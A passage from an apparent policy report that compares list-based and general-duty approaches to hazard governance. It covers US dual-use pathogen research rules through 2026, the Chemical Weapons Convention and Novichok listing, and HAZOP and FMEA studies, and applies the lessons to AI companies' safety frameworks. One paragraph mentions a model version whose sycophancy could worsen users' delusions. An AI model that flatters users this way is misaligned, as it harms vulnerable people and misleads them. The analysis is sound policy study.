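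The footnote on mirror life came 19 months after the warning, which is quick for a biological list. In 2010, scientists identified a form of the common bacterium *Bacillus cereus* that causes a disease like anthrax, and US regulators took six years to add it to their list of controlled agents. Officials also acted on mirror life years before anyone could do the harm. That is about as well as a list can work, but it depended on scientists who looked beyond the list, worked out the danger and were willing to argue against their own field of research. The footnote won't help with the next invention of this kind until somebody gives a similar warning. It also leaves some doubt about whether it covers the early steps, because a laboratory can work on mirror molecules for years without creating a mirror organism.

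### The case against lists of organisms

Millett and colleagues' main criticism, in *Health Security*, is that a list of species rests on the assumption that an organism's name shows what it can do. That was once roughly true, but biologists now move parts of one organism into another, and sometimes design proteins that come from no organism. The species that supplied a part may therefore be a very poor guide to the risk of the finished product. For example, a virus assembled from several families may fall outside the US rules on controlled agents even if some of its genes come from an agent on the list.

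Names can also cover too much. Some countries put export controls on "SARS-related coronaviruses" before the COVID-19 pandemic. Those rules could have restricted access to the new virus when it was already infecting people around the world and scientists badly needed samples.

In a 2009 survey cited in the commentary, more than two thirds of the life scientists who said their work had "dual-use potential" were doing research that the later US policy would not have covered. This is good evidence that policymakers and scientists had different ideas of what might be misused. It does not show that two thirds of the dangerous work escaped review, because the scientists were describing their own projects and "potential" is a much weaker word than "concern". The advisory board had also deliberately excluded most dual-use work, so a large gap was intended. Measuring how much serious risk the list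 missed would have required assessing the uncovered projects individually.

A list may cause harm as well as leave gaps. *Microbial threat lists* argues that the US list of controlled agents could make society more vulnerable to biological attack. Heavy rules can discourage scientists, including those who would have developed treatments, from studying the listed organisms.

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments manage security risks in science, goes beyond criticising the choice of names and argues that concern depends on context rather than being a fixed property of an organism or experiment. The context includes who is doing the work, what they already know, where they do it and who might use the result. The same study might add almost nothing to public knowledge in one year and supply a missing step in another. If Evans is right, even a perfect list of experiments would sometimes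 lead to the wrong decision, because the description of an experiment doesn't contain the information needed to judge its danger.

The argument explains the risk persuasively, but it is harder to turn into a rule. Someone has to judge the context, and the person best placed to do so is often the researcher who wants to do the experiment. Two universities could also reach opposite conclusions about the same project without either making an obvious mistake.

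### What a list is good for

The people who apply these rules tend to value lists more than the critics do. A university biosafety officer may have to handle hundreds of projects, from cancer to crop disease, without being an expert on most of them. Checking 200 projects against a list of 15 names might take an afternoon. If a proper risk assessment took one day per project, reviewing them all would take most of a working year, and the officer would have less time for the two or three that need attention.

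A list can also raise awareness among biologists, many of whom never think of their work as a security matter. Answering questions on a form about specific agents and effects makes some of them consider security for the first time, which can be useful even when they answer no.

Institutions can also treat the list as a minimum. The 2014 policy let them review work outside the 15 agents, and some do go beyond what the rules require. But this depends on institutions volunteering for extra work, and the ones most willing to do so are probably not the ones that most need it.

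*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant thought that a list of agents would help because "people need guidance", but feared that it would become so absolute that "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay". The participants were a selected group, so the workshop can't show how common this view is.

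Millett and colleagues consider lists of organisms excellent for controlling physical access, for example when a law makes it a crime to possess a certain pathogen, because a police officer or customs inspector needs to know exactly what is illegal. They object to using the same list to decide which research deserves a closer look, where the purpose is partly to anticipate new risks. They recommend that regulators first decide what they want to prevent, then identify the biological functions that could cause it, and only then choose a tool. They also want every list to state whether its entries are examples or a complete set, and to have a process for removing entries as well as adding them.

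### The first attempts to replace the list

Instead of relying on a list of 15 names, regulators could describe the result they feared and cover any experiment likely to produce it. The advisory board proposed this in 2016 for research that might create a pandemic pathogen. Its definition covered work reasonably expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, whatever organism the researchers started with. Epstein, who was a biosecurity official in the White House science office in 2017, calls this a significant advance and the first definition in the field based on risk instead of a list.

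Some scientists replied that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein answers that a safety review has to rely on reasonable expectations, because it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether it should have been started.

The White House adopted a similar definition in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put it into practice that December. Over the next seven years, HHS reviewed only four projects under it. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. People who had helped write the policy were very surprised that there were so few. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same place, and some may have misunderstood the definition.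 Still, either many professionals did not understand the rule or most of the relevant work was never reviewed, and Epstein finds neither possibility very reassuring.

This is important evidence that an open definition does not automatically find more. A rule that covers any pathogen can still miss most of them if it depends on people recognising that their own project qualifies. The wording also allowed a long political fight. In a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for "gain-of-function" work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Anthony Fauci, who led one of its institutes, insisted that it had not. Epstein traces the argument to two meanings of the phrase, with Paul meaning any work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci meaning work that required the special review.

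After COVID-19, the advisory board reviewed both sets of rules. Its draft advice would have widened the pandemic definition beyond pathogens with high death rates, because COVID-19 kills a small share of those it infects yet caused a global disaster. The board also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times. In its final advice, early in 2023, it recommended ending the 15-agent limit and considering work on any human, animal or plant pathogen that might have one of the seven effects. Virologists worried about where the boundary would be. The main request of an editorial by Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023) was its title, *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*.

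In May 2024, the White House issued a compromise policy that kept a list of agents for DURC but made it much longer. The list covered every agent on the government's control list, all microbes in the highest of NIH's four risk groups, and most in the second highest, as NIH explained to the scientists it funds. The policy had a separate category for pathogens with pandemic potential. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the policy as broader than the old rules but narrower than the previous year's proposal.

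Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus and found it much clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The people at the October workshop, who would have had to apply it, found it hard to understand. One biosafety professional worried about having to review "every one of the E. coli on campus", because scientists change which hosts those bacteria can infect all the time. This fear seems mistaken, since the policy's high-risk groups did not include ordinary laboratory *E. coli*. But if a biosafety professional could misread the policy so badly, many of the scientists probably would have too.

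### The policy of July 2026

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for its replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Several experts told Science that the order was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. NIH and other agencies then paused 40 projects, Huxiu reports. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

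The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaced all the earlier ones. HHS described it as focused on the possible consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens".

| Policy | Agents covered | What the work must also do |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents | Be likely to have one of seven effects |
| 2017, pandemic pathogens | Any | Be likely to produce a highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen |
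| 2024, never in effect | A much longer list for DURC, and a general description for pandemic pathogens | Be likely to have a specified effect |
| 2026 | Any | Risk one of seven outcomes and possibly cause significant harm to society |

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the effects listed in 2012, so the government has removed the list of agents and kept the list of effects. This closes most of the gap in the grid. H2N2 research and recreating horsepox would now count, provided the result could cause significant harm to society. The first outcome, enhancing an agent's "harmful consequences", is broad enough to be almost a catch-all.

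The policy is also much stricter. Earlier rules mostly required review, but the government will no longer fund work that meets the new definition. A single independent body must first review any project that might meet it. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work qualifies. Those who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years.

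Because the penalties are strict and the terms are vague, researchers have good reason to avoid any work that might be covered. The workshop participant's fear about *E. coli* is more realistic under the 2026 policy, because no list of agents rules those bacteria out. Coverage depends on whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy illustrates with examples such as a surge in hospital admissions but does not define numerically. The policy does require that experts judge an outcome reasonably likely and not merely possible, which should exclude most routine work. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes that the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch says the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", in a Science report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists'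 *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The independent body may randomly audit up to 25% of the projects whose researchers said the rules did not apply, which could help with the problem of the four reviews in seven years. If 1,000 researchers answered no and an audit of 250 found five mistakes, the body could estimate that there were about 20 mistakes among the 1,000. Officials have not had such a figure before. It would include only unreported work that met the definition, not dangers outside the seven outcomes.

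The US policy still mostly does not control research done without federal money. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report risky work that others pay for, but the policy does not ban that work. It only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar procedures. A private company would be as free to recreate horsepox in Canada as Tonix was. The US government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

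Research done entirely on computers is mostly outside the policy too, even if it produces a design for a new pathogen. The rules apply when somebody proposes to make the organism, or when the work involves a country or institution of concern. The White House plans to set up a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but not yet to regulate them.

Much depends on NIH's rules for applying the policy, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, showed none by mid-November. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page states that the research it has flagged will stay paused until those rules exist. In a separate draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposes to extend its general biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Doing both would answer one of the main objections to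 broad rules.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier safety frameworks share the weakness that the workshop participant described. Google treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, so it treats anything outside its list as automatically okay. US officials narrowed DURC by requiring two conditions to be met together, and OpenAI similarly requires five before it tracks a risk.

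The US government and OpenAI also both decided to stop looking for new kinds of risk. The government removed novel categories from its advisory board's duties in 2012, and OpenAI dropped its workstream on unknown unknowns in 2025.

The comparison is weaker for the contents of the lists. The 15 agents were inputs to an experiment, so a scientist could check whether a project used one before starting it. AI companies have no equivalent, because a single general model may help with biology, hacking and fraud, and nobody can look up its abilities before training it. Their threat categories are closer to the seven effects. So the argument that a species name no longer predicts what an organism can do is a strong objection to the old US list but doesn't apply directly to an AI framework.

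The best practical defence of biological lists is that thousands of laboratories need a rule that a busy officer can apply in minutes. This defence is also less convincing for AI, because a frontier company releases a few major models a year and employs specialists who can spend weeks looking for unlisted harms from each one. The company still needs clear thresholds for deciding how to respond to what they find, but it has less reason to limit the search to save time.

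A vague rule for AI would probably also tempt companies to decide that their models were fine, because they interpret their own voluntary frameworks and lose money if they delay a model. In biology, the government interprets the policy and can take away a scientist's funding, so vague wording makes scientists too cautious, and tuberculosis research stops. A broad rule for AI would therefore need an outside judge even more than the biology policy, which already has one.

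US biology rules and company frameworks also differ in whom they cover. The US rules apply to federally funded research and miss privately funded laboratories. A company's framework covers its own models, however they are funded, but has no effect on competitors. Persuading one company to add a category is therefore like adding horsepox to the US list without extending the rules to Canada, which closes the gap only for laboratories the rules already covered.

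Biology reviews usually come before the experiment because the result itself may be dangerous, and a virus that escapes can't be recalled. AI companies have mostly focused their safeguards on release, though OpenAI moved closer to the biologists' approach after the Hugging Face breach.

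## The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban by purpose

Under the US biology policy of 2012, work on an agent outside the list didn't count as research of concern. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 with 193 members, also has lists of substances, but its ban also covers unlisted poisons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty and inspects laboratories and factories.

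### A ban on every poison, with exceptions

In Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the OPCW, member states promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. These chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion.

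The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on poisoning people, such as some rocket fuels
- law enforcement, including riot control

*What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, points out that prohibition is therefore the default. If a chemist invents a new poison, using it as a weapon is already illegal, and states don't have to negotiate a new ban.

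The condition about quantities lets inspectors check more than a person's intentions. A waterworks that holds 20 tonnes of chlorine to treat a city's water is plainly within the rules. If a village swimming pool held the same amount, an inspector would have good reason to ask what it was for, even without evidence of a plot.

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention similarly covers microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. But the treaty has no formal way to verify that states comply, and its wording gives scientists little idea of which research is acceptable, according to the National Academies' *Governance in Theory and Practice* (2018). A general ban can therefore work legally without a list, but people still need more specific guidance for their daily work.

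### What the schedules decide

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They determine what states must routinely declare and which sites inspectors visit. The annex that contains them states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

| Group | Chemicals in it | Routine duties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Those with high weapons potential and little or no permitted use, such as sarin | Make only small amounts at a few declared facilities; report transfers; accept inspections |
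| Schedule 2 | Significant risks that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, including key weapons ingredients | Declare plants and accept inspections; follow controls on transfers |
| Schedule 3 | Risks that industry may make in large commercial quantities, such as phosgene | Declare plants and accept inspections |
| Certain unlisted organic chemicals | A broad class defined by general features | Report factories that make more than a set amount |

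The OPCW also receives some information about factories that make none of the scheduled chemicals (last row), because the negotiators did not limit even its routine work to named substances and families.

Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules. The world makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for inspectors to follow. The Trench adds that none of the negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed anyone would again choose chlorine as a weapon, since it had last been used as one in the First World War. They were wrong, and by 2018 the OPCW was investigating its use in an attack on Douma, in Syria. If the schedules had defined the ban, that error would have left chlorine attacks outside the treaty. The treaty still covers them because it defines the ban by purpose.

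The couple could do the same by telling the babysitter to keep their daughter from any serious harm, and to check the stairs, the oven and the bleach every half hour. The babysitter would then be responsible for stopping the child from climbing towards an open window, even though the couple had not mentioned windows.

### Novichok from Salisbury to the schedules

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed. Rumours about them had circulated for years when the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011, but the advisers had no information to confirm them. The convention's schedules had not changed since 1997, so they did not list the Novichok agent that someone used in England in 2018.

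The dates below come from Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) and the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Kelle worked at the OPCW until 2019.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and Skripal's daughter in Salisbury |
| 30 June 2018 | The same agent poisoned people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died |
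| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of agents to Schedule 1 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submitted a rival package of five additions |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council backed the first proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The council rejected the Russian package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both to the full conference of member states |
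| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopted the first proposal and a reduced version of Russia's |
| 7 June 2020 | The additions took effect |

Changing the list took 27 months, but under the general ban Britain could make a legal case before the substance was on a schedule. Nine days after the Salisbury attack, it told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated in the use of chemical weapons. It also accused Russia of failing for many years to declare weapons programmes that dated from the 1970s. Russia called the accusations unfounded, and the two governments argued about who had carried out the attack.

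Part of the delay came from the evidence required to list a chemical. The OPCW's director-general found that one group of chemicals in the Russian package did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia eventually dropped it. Those criteria include whether anyone has already developed, made or used the chemical as a weapon, although states can also list one because it resembles a listed agent or is toxic enough to serve as a weapon. Caution is sensible for a list that brings inspections and strict limits on production, but it would have been much more dangerous if the ban had covered only listed chemicals.

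### What the late listing cost

Once the agents were on Schedule 1, states had to tell the OPCW whenever they transferred one to another country. A state already working with them at an undeclared laboratory, perhaps to develop an antidote, had to declare the site by 2 October 2020 if it meant to continue the following year. Inspectors would then visit as soon as possible. For a new facility, the state had to send in its plans at least 180 days before work began.

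The first annual report on past work with Novichoks had to cover only the period from 7 June 2020, so a state with a legitimate research programme never had to include its earlier work in its routine reports. Because the agents were listed late, the OPCW lacked that information for the treaty's first 23 years. A state that held Novichoks as weapons still had to declare them, because the separate duty to declare chemical weapons covers anything that meets the treaty's general definition, listed or not.

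Earlier listing probably would not have prevented the Salisbury attack, because routine inspectors go to the sites that governments declare, and a government hiding a weapon would be unlikely to declare the laboratory that made it. But listing might have helped people respond. In 2018 the OPCW's advisers could find no verifiable published data on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them or how to treat victims. The OPCW has since added reference data on some of the newly listed chemicals to the database it uses to analyse samples.

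The longer list was soon out of date. Kelle counted roughly 300 billion possible molecules in the two families covered by the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal, even with some variants left out. Yet when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found a related agent that was on none of the schedules. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

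Navalny survived that attack but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs. Russia had claimed that he died naturally. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) calls the poisoning a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the treaty's schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. No one could reasonably have expected the negotiators to anticipate the use of epibatidine, and the treaty did not require them to.

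### Where a ban by purpose is weak

A chemist can usually tell whether a substance is on a schedule by comparing its structure with the entries, but intent is much harder to establish. Quantity is good evidence of intent when a factory has tonnes of a chemical it can't explain, but it helps little against an assassin, who might need less poison than a lawful research laboratory holds. Kelle notes that officials who are not chemists find even the structural comparison impractical, which is one reason they prefer lists.

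States have ways to question each other's intentions, but these depend on political will. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia four questions about the 2020 poisoning. Russia quickly replied with a long set of documents that did not address them, and accused several European governments of misusing the treaty. The next month, 55 states repeated the request. They could also have requested a challenge inspection, in which inspectors go to a suspect site at another state's request, but the treaty encourages members to treat this as a last resort, as The Trench explains. None had requested one by the time Kelle wrote. Kelle doubts an inspection would have proved who was responsible, and expects it would have divided the members further.

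States also disagree about which purposes count as permitted. The treaty allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and it bans riot control agents such as tear gas only as a method of warfare. It does not name chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which can make people unconscious. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the general purpose criterion still applies to them if they meet the definition of a toxic chemical. That leaves open whether the police may use them. When Russian forces ended the siege of a Moscow theatre in 2002, they pumped in such a chemical, and more than a hundred hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. Almost two decades later, in 2021, the member states settled part of the question. They decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions and over Russia's opposition, that spraying such chemicals is not consistent with the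 law enforcement exception.

The other weakness is that people tend to treat the schedules as the real rule. The Trench reports that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the general criterion, and that chlorine's absence from them repeatedly causes confusion about whether it can be a chemical weapon. The workshop participant feared that in biology anything outside the list would become "automatically okay". This has partly happened with chemical weapons, even though the treaty's text rules it out. Kelle wants the members to reaffirm the general criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states. A general duty seems to need such reminders, since officials use the list every week and may go years without having to think about the duty.

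### What an AI company would need to copy

This design is useful because the general duty sets the scope of the rule, while the list guides routine effort. If the list is incomplete, inspectors may look in the wrong places, but the omission doesn't permit anyone to cause the harm.

An AI company could write a policy in this form by promising not to release or continue training any model that it had good reason to believe would make severe harm substantially more likely. The policy would list the threats the company always tests for and state that the promise also covers threats not on the list. Google's framework currently treats a model that reaches none of its listed capability levels as an acceptable risk. Under the broader promise, that result would mean only that the routine tests had found nothing.

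A purpose test would not work for chatbots, because a company that releases one nearly always has a lawful purpose, just as a vaccine researcher does. The duty would have to depend on likely consequences, as it does in the 2026 US biology policy. It would also need a defined trigger, or staff could always decide that their reasons for concern were not good enough. For instance, the company could require a written decision whenever an employee or outside researcher described a believable route to severe harm. The testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt slightly off might not have met that standard, since they could not identify the problem. But if someone had explained how flattery could worsen a user's delusions, the company would have had to respond with a written decision, even though sycophancy was on no list.

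The other states would be harder to replace. Members of the Convention can question one another, and the OPCW has its own inspectors and a network of laboratories. A company writes its own framework, decides whether it applies and can rewrite it when it likes. It could therefore add in a week what took the diplomats 27 months. But OpenAI removed persuasion just as easily, whereas under the Convention one state's objection can send a schedule change to the full conference.

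So a company that adopted a general duty would need to give an outsider the right to ask about unlisted dangers, see the relevant evidence and publish an assessment of the company's answer. METR's review of Anthropic's automated research rating came fairly close, but it concerned a threat that Anthropic had chosen to list. Russia's reply about Navalny also suggests that a right to ask questions achieves little if a bad answer has no consequences. A company can't easily penalize itself for a bad answer, which is a reason to put the general duty in law, where a regulator could delay a release or fine the developer.

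## How many hazards HAZOP and FMEA find

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans even poisons that nobody has listed, but a general duty like this can't help people avoid an accident that nobody foresaw. An AI company that promised to act on every serious danger would still need a way to find those dangers. Engineers and hospitals have the same problem, and many use methods that generate possible hazards by rule instead of taking them from a list. HAZOP and FMEA are two of the best known. Estimates of how many hazards they find vary widely, but a single review missed at least one in every comparison described here.

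### HAZOP on one pipe and tank

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s, and *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) describes it as almost universally accepted. In a HAZOP, people who design and run a plant go through its drawings together, while a leader keeps them to the procedure and someone takes notes.

Suppose a pump sends a flammable solvent through a pipe into a storage tank. A HAZOP team chooses that section of the plant and agrees that it should fill the tank to 80% and stop. The team then combines a parameter, such as flow or level, with a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". Each sensible combination describes a possible deviation from the design. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards already exist.

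| Guide word and parameter | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Someone left a valve closed | The pump overheats | A sensor stops the pump |
| More level | The level gauge sticks | Solvent overflows and may catch fire | None, so the team recommends a separate high-level alarm |
| Reverse flow | The pump stops while the tank is full | Solvent runs back and contaminates the supply | A one-way valve |

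When the team runs out of deviations, it moves to the next section. This takes a long time on a real plant. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) describes a HAZOP of part of an offshore oil project in which 12 people worked full-time for eight days on 71 drawings and made 46 recommendations.

### FMEA on the same equipment

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the parts instead of the process. The team lists each component, asks how it could fail and works out the effect of each failure. In a hospital, the "components" are usually steps in a procedure, such as prescribing a drug or taking a blood sample.

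The team also scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to notice. It multiplies the three scores to decide what to deal with first. For the solvent tank, the results might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity × probability × difficulty of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Sticks at a low reading | The tank overflows | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |
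| Valve | Jams closed | The pump overheats | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 |
| Pump | Stops | The tank does not fill | 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 |

FMEA ranks failures by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, which is questionable. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores only put failures in order, so an 8 for severity is not twice as bad as a 4. A minor failure that happens often (3 × 8 × 8) and a grave one that happens rarely (8 × 3 × 8) both come to 192. Adding one point for severity raises the minor failure to 256 but the grave one only to 216. A team can therefore identify a serious hazard and still rank it too low.

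Both methods identified the overflow, although nobody had written "overflow" on a list beforehand. HAZOP found it by combining the words "more" and "level", and FMEA by considering a stuck gauge. This is an advantage over a closed list of threat categories. The deviations in a HAZOP can also be nearly complete, because the level in a tank, for example, can only be right, too high or too low. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, list this among the method's attractions, but add that the results depend critically on the skill of the leader and the team.

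The rule supplies only the question, so if nobody in the room knows that the gauge tends to stick in cold weather, asking about "more level" may not reveal it. Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested HAZOP against parallel analyses, other methods and real accidents. It attributed many of the omissions to the way people search, which is closer to following rules of thumb than a procedure that guarantees an answer. Primatech, a process safety firm, warns that teams will probably miss important deviations if they just pick them from a standard set.

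Three decades of improvements have not removed this limit. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) reviewed those efforts in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* and still listed the quality of human imagination among the main challenges for HAZOP and FMEA.

### Comparing reviews with real accidents

Since no one knows how many hazards there are, researchers measure an analysis's completeness against substitutes, such as the accidents that happened, a second team's findings, or a reference set built by searching the same plant in several ways. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, complained that critics often called safety analyses incomplete although the methods had received little scientific evaluation.

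Accidents are the most obvious test of a hazard identification method, because each one shows that a hazard existed. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. For each of four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, they then judged which contributing causes it would have identified.

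| Type of cause | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All causes | 55% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and mistakes about what state the process was in were the hardest causes to identify. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and similar tools rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. This is part of the case for STPA, a method that starts from losses.

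The Finnish figures are rough. Nobody ran the four methods on the plants, and people who already know how an accident happened may overestimate how easily they would have predicted it. But accident records are an unfairly hard test, because they leave out the hazards that plants found and fixed, and so contain too many of the ones that people missed.

Shebl and colleagues studied real reviews in which two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then looked up 22 incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common kind of incident in the records.

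The teams' lists left out the most frequent problem, missed doses, even though the teams included people who knew the work well and had mapped the process accurately. Missing a dose is a fairly obvious way for treatment to go wrong, and in a HAZOP the word "no" would have led straight to it. However, the sample was small, at 22 incidents, and none of the incidents the researchers matched to the lists had caused more than minor harm.

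MacGregor's *Results Matter* cites an analysis of 21 major industrial accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated between 1998 and 2008. The accidents killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing failure was that the plant's hazard review had not identified a credible cause. But the analysis covers only plants where something went wrong, so it can't show what share of hazards an ordinary review misses.

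### Searching one plant in several ways

A Danish project got closer to a full count of hazards. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981), J. R. Taylor, a risk analyst at Risø National Laboratory, had already tried to measure what an analysis leaves out. For *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982), Taylor, Hansen and colleagues applied several methods to a new methanol distillation unit, then watched as the company started it up.

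After the HAZOP, the team did an action error analysis, in which they considered what would happen if an operator did each step too early, too late, in the wrong way or not at all. The HAZOP led to 12 design changes and the action error analysis to 23. Much of what the HAZOP missed concerned the operating procedures, which were not available during the HAZOP. The team also spent 20 minutes on a checklist based on about 2,000 past accidents and found one more potential hazard.

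The plant had about 200 significant hazards that could be identified from its drawings, and HAZOP and action error analysis together found 99% of them. Starting the plant revealed about 20 more that were not visible on any drawing, so the two methods had found about 90% of the total.

That is an impressive result, but it came from several methods used together. The 90% figure is also accurate only if no hazards remained to be found, and the authors wrote their report immediately after the unit started up. If another 30 hazards had appeared over the next ten years, completeness would have been about 80%, so the 90% is best read as an upper limit.

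A list helped with this open search. For the methanol unit, the team used forms with common causes printed on them and a space for others. It recorded 19 potential disturbances, compared with nine in an earlier review of similar equipment without the printed causes. The team had also learned from that earlier review, so the list may not explain the whole increase. But the authors thought it stimulated people's imagination, especially late in a long session when they were tired. A list of prompts is much less risky than a closed list because people can add to it.

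A review can also look more complete by listing every remote possibility, so Taylor and colleagues measured discrimination, the share of identified hazards that turn out to be significant. It was about 90%. A computer program may do much worse. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that reviewers judged only 10% to 30% of the scenarios from one automated system correct and useful. A safety team that received 1,000 such scenarios would have to read at least 700 bad ones.

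### Comparing one team with another

MacGregor compared HAZOP with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), in which analysts follow material through a plant and work out what happens when each component fails or an operator makes a mistake. Three companies had already commissioned HAZOPs and were satisfied with them.

| Plant | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 62 | 93 |
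| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit, part of a refinery | 688 | 1,470 |
| Total | 822 | 1,682 |

HAZOP listed 49% as many causes as PFFM, but this ratio doesn't show what share of the hazards HAZOP found, because the two lists may contain different causes. MacGregor checked this at the coking unit by removing every cause that appeared in both reviews. That left 95 causes found only in the HAZOP and 1,024 found only in PFFM. About 70% of the PFFM causes were missing from the HAZOP, and about 14% of the HAZOP entries were missing from PFFM.

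MacGregor runs an engineering firm and promotes PFFM, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. For the two smaller plants, the PFFM numbers came from worksheets prepared from the drawings, without a full team meeting. The HAZOP teams had also skipped parts of their own method, and two of the three had not considered fire. The comparison is good evidence that companies accept incomplete HAZOPs, but weaker evidence that PFFM would outperform a properly done HAZOP. Even on MacGregor's account, the operators in the HAZOP meetings thought of problems that no one could have found from the drawings, such as problems with where equipment stood and how it was maintained.

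The hospital study *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) was more neutral. The researchers ran two workshops on the same day about a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One workshop used a version of FMEA designed for healthcare. The other used SWIFT, a quicker method in which a leader asks "what if" questions. The same two people led both workshops, but each had a different group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer.

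The FMEA workshop identified 72 risks and the SWIFT workshop 61. Only 16 of the 72 FMEA risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, and another 14 had a partial match. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list and 11 had a partial match. In an earlier study by Shebl's group, two teams both used FMEA and mapped the process in similar ways, but their lists also had only a few risks in common.

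Neither workshop was ideal. None of the participants had used the methods before. The SWIFT workshop had two hours and the FMEA workshop had six, and nine of the ten participants wanted more time. But many hospitals would have to work under similar conditions.

### The practitioners' reply

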